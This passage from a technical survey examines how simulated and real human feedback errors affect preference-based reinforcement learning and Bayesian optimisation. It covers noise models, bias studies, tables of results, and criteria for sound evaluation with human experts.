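Adjusting β can't fully solve this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared a default β, a fitted β and the true model of each simulated bias. Fitting β helped, but it couldn't always capture a systematic bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model (with β = 10) did far more damage than the biases did when the learner knew about them. For example, if a person sees only four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby, a learner that assumes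 they saw everything will conclude that they don't much value a large reward further away.

Researchers have proposed alternatives. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) applies the same idea to a person's overall behaviour instead of to each choice separately, so it can represent consistent mistakes. It predicted human behaviour better than the standard model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each comparison its own β, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less.

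### Errors that depend on what is being compared

In later simulators, the chance of an error depends on the question. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, cover six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations. For comparisons, they add noise to the underlying rewards instead of flipping labels, so mistakes occur mainly when the clips are of similar quality. They call for studies with people to determine realistic noise levels.

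Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such structure matters when the number of errors stays the same. They used RIME, which filters out or reverses labels that look wrong. The table shows average returns over five training runs. "Similar clips" means the teacher errs on clips that resemble each other, and "learner unsure" means it errs on clips that the learner's reward model scores almost equally.

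| Task and share of wrong labels | Random flips | Similar clips | Learner unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Running, 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |
| Walking, 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| Walking, 40% | 120 | 360 | 113 |

Wrong labels can thus do far more or far less harm than the same number of random flips. RIME was built to handle random flips, and in 94% of the noise settings on the running task, at least one method with no protection against errors beat it.

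Li and colleagues also used a vision-language model as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. The smallest version of the model got 46% of comparisons wrong, but the learner still scored −201, compared with −2,237 after the same share of random flips. Most of the wrong answers concerned nearly identical images. With a larger version that made 7% errors, the learner did worse than with random flips, though that comparison rests on a single run. Li and colleagues suggest that such errors resemble human ones, but they leave studies of people to future work.

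Simulators can also be built from human data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) draws simulated choices from a large reward model trained on real human feedback. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) uses a model fitted to the preferences of 35 chemists. These simulators can reproduce tastes that people share, including mistaken ones. But the first still adds Boltzmann noise, and the second always gives the same answer to the same question, so neither simulates an expert who tires or changes their mind.

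### How people's answers differ

Policies trained on human labels sometimes do about as well on average as those trained on scripted labels, but they can still do much worse on a single task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two on seven datasets and reported average scores of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. On one walking dataset, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, a drop of about five times the standard error across training runs.

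People's error rates are less certain than the standard assumption of 10% implies. In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022), eight students saw plots of three functions for two minutes each. After each plot, they answered 25 questions from memory about which of two points was higher. Their scores ranged from 52% to 88% and averaged 73%, which is an error rate of 27%. Most of this spread could be chance, because the 24 scores have a standard deviation of 9.9 points, and chance alone would produce 8.9 if everyone had the same 73% accuracy. The algorithm chose the questions to be informative, so the error rate may not apply to ordinary comparisons.

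Different people also make the same mistakes. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, five volunteers compared clips and were shown each clip's true total reward to use in close calls. The paper reports that in some comparisons most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. If five people each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, a majority would be wrong on fewer than 1 question in 100. The paper illustrates shared mistakes but does not measure how common they are.

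Whether such an answer is a mistake depends on what the person is judging. Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 per coin and 50 at its destination. In the first clip, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the second, it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. B-Pref's perfect teacher prefers the first clip. But the vehicle needs three extra moves to undo the detour, so a person who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the second.

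Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed that people can shift between these two standards. They taught participants the same rewards in a delivery game like this one, then displayed either each clip's total reward or its loss compared with the best possible decisions. Each display moved people's choices towards the standard it showed, though nobody told them to use it. Training people in one standard also moved their choices towards it, and rewording the question did so in some settings.

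None of B-Pref's simulated teachers tires or drifts, but fatigue may affect real people's feedback. When participants learned a standard in one game and applied it in another, only the simpler standard, total reward, carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder standard tired people out, and the participants who learned it did report more trouble concentrating. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people had half a second per step to advise an agent, and sessions ended when they thought it had learned the task or got tired of advising it.

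### Policies that meet real advisers

In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) tested whether a policy trained with a scripted coach can learn from a human one. First, the agent earns rewards for following scripted advice, such as a point to head for. Next, a person coaches it through a new task by clicking on the screen. Finally, a second policy learns to imitate the successful attempts without advice.

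With a simulated four-legged robot, 30 minutes of human coaching worked about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with 3,000 more pieces of scripted feedback. In a grid world, coaching did slightly worse than demonstrations, and its results varied more. Each condition had only two or three runs, and all the coaches were researchers at the same university. The experiment shows that scripted advice can prepare a policy for human advice, but it doesn't test resistance to bad advice, because the agent had learned to obey and the coaches were trying to help.

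Human trials in Bayesian optimisation have mostly tested helpful advice too. In the memory experiment, the students' answers clearly sped up the search. Simulated experts who were right only half the time made the search worse, while those with at least 60% accuracy did no harm by the end. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) had chemical engineering postgraduates choose among proposed experiments and ran the same optimiser 32 times without a person for comparison.

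Gupta, Shilton and colleagues (2023) designed *BO-Muse* around their observation that experts tend to stay too close to what has already worked. The expert leads the search, and the algorithm adds unfamiliar candidates to counter this tendency. The researchers tested the method with human experts in real experiments. An expert who proposes experiments influences which evidence becomes available, and a fixed list of ratings can't represent that influence.

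### An expert who responds to the policy

Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a chemist who sees the results may reverse an earlier preference, which FICBO's fixed expert never does. People can also adapt to the algorithm, which can make false answers useful.

In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) showed 21 people a curve and had them report its height at points chosen by a Bayesian optimiser. The participants could see the optimiser's current predictions, and many of their answers were far from the truth. For example, someone could overstate a height to draw the search towards an unexplored region nearby. On average, the optimiser reached higher scores, and reached them faster, with the participants' answers than with true values. A reliability filter that compared their answers with the truth would have rejected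 some of the most useful ones.

Steering the optimiser depends on understanding it. In a small pilot that did not display predictions, people were much worse at steering. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated a user who plans answers to steer the optimiser. Planned answers beat truthful ones when the user understood the optimiser perfectly, but the results worsened when the user misunderstood it.

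Other recent models describe people who act sensibly on false beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates someone who sees an object and must remember it while walking to the matching end of a maze. The person's memory fades, so they may confidently go the wrong way. An observer could work out how forgetful they were from fewer than 100 steps, but the study used the same model to generate and interpret the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that people forget in this way.

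Confirmation bias could make an expert resist correction. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a person who notices a failure with probability at most C(1 − m)ᵖ, where m is the success rate they expect and p is above 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects success half the time notices at most 25% of failures, and someone who expects it 90% of the time notices at most 1%. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person can get stuck on an inferior option forever.

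Biechy and colleagues also show how hard it can be to detect a bias from choices alone. If an option succeeds 20% of the time but a person mistakes half of its failures for successes, they behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 60% of the time. Confirmation bias is easier to expose if the observer can force the option to fail, because after a long enough run of failures an unbiased person gives up on it and a biased one continues. Biechy and colleagues tested their theory on simulations and a language model. A policy such as FICBO has an advantage over their observer because it measures the outcomes itself.

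### An expert who earns trust first

An expert could also give good advice until the policy relies on it, then start to mislead. None of the experiments with trained optimisers or human advisers described here tests this. The mixed workflows in Box²-Bench come closest, and a useful start didn't make their later errors more harmful. But the model received each workflow all at once, so it had no record of successes on which to build trust.

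A learner that assumes a fixed expert would be vulnerable if the expert changed. Suppose the expert is equally likely at first to be the good or the inverted expert from the earlier example, who are right 80% and 20% of the time. After ten correct answers, the odds that the expert is good are 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. If the expert then starts getting every answer wrong, it takes ten wrong answers to return to even odds.

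A learner that allows a 1% chance that the expert switches before each answer recovers much faster. Even after a long run of correct answers, it keeps about a 1.3% probability that the next answer will come from an inverted expert. After three wrong answers in a row, the probability that the expert has switched rises to 51%. This learner will occasionally raise a false alarm, since a good expert makes three mistakes in a row 0.8% of the time. Training tasks in which some experts switch partway through could teach a policy to allow for switches too. πBO's fading schedule offers some protection without this training, because an expert who switches late has little influence left.

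### What a sound test needs

The test should include kinds of error that were absent from training, because a new expert drawn from the same simulator tests only whether the policy learned that simulator. The test should also compare good, bad and no feedback, as Box²-Bench does, on the same tasks, with the same starting points and measurement noise. This comparison reveals any harm from bad advice and distinguishes a policy that uses feedback well from one that blindly trusts the expert or ignores them.

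Finally, the test should use several human experts, including some who hold the mistaken beliefs in question. Giving several people the same questions reveals shared errors, and repeating questions separates careless slips from stable mistakes. A person who is wrong 27% of the time purely through random slips will answer a repeated question differently 39% of the time, while a person whose mistakes are stable will always give the same answer. Repeats late in the session can also reveal fatigue or drift.

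| Evaluation | Errors absent from training | Good, bad and no feedback | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICBO | Yes | Partly | No |
| IMBUE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No |
| SCOPE | Partly | Yes | No |
| Memory experiment | No training on simulated errors | Bad feedback only from simulated experts | Yes |
| Teachable Reinforcement Learning | No | No bad advice | Yes |

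Human experts are what these studies most often lack, and the two studies in the table that used them didn't test people who gave consistently bad advice. A first human trial of a policy like FICBO need not take much of the experts' time. HL-MBO's two physicists needed only about an hour for their comparisons. A few dozen engineers could compare wings in the same way, and researchers could replay their answers in thousands of simulated searches. The number of engineers would still limit what the trial could show about people, however many searches the researchers ran. Testing experts who respond to the policy would take more work, because each would have to be present during the search.
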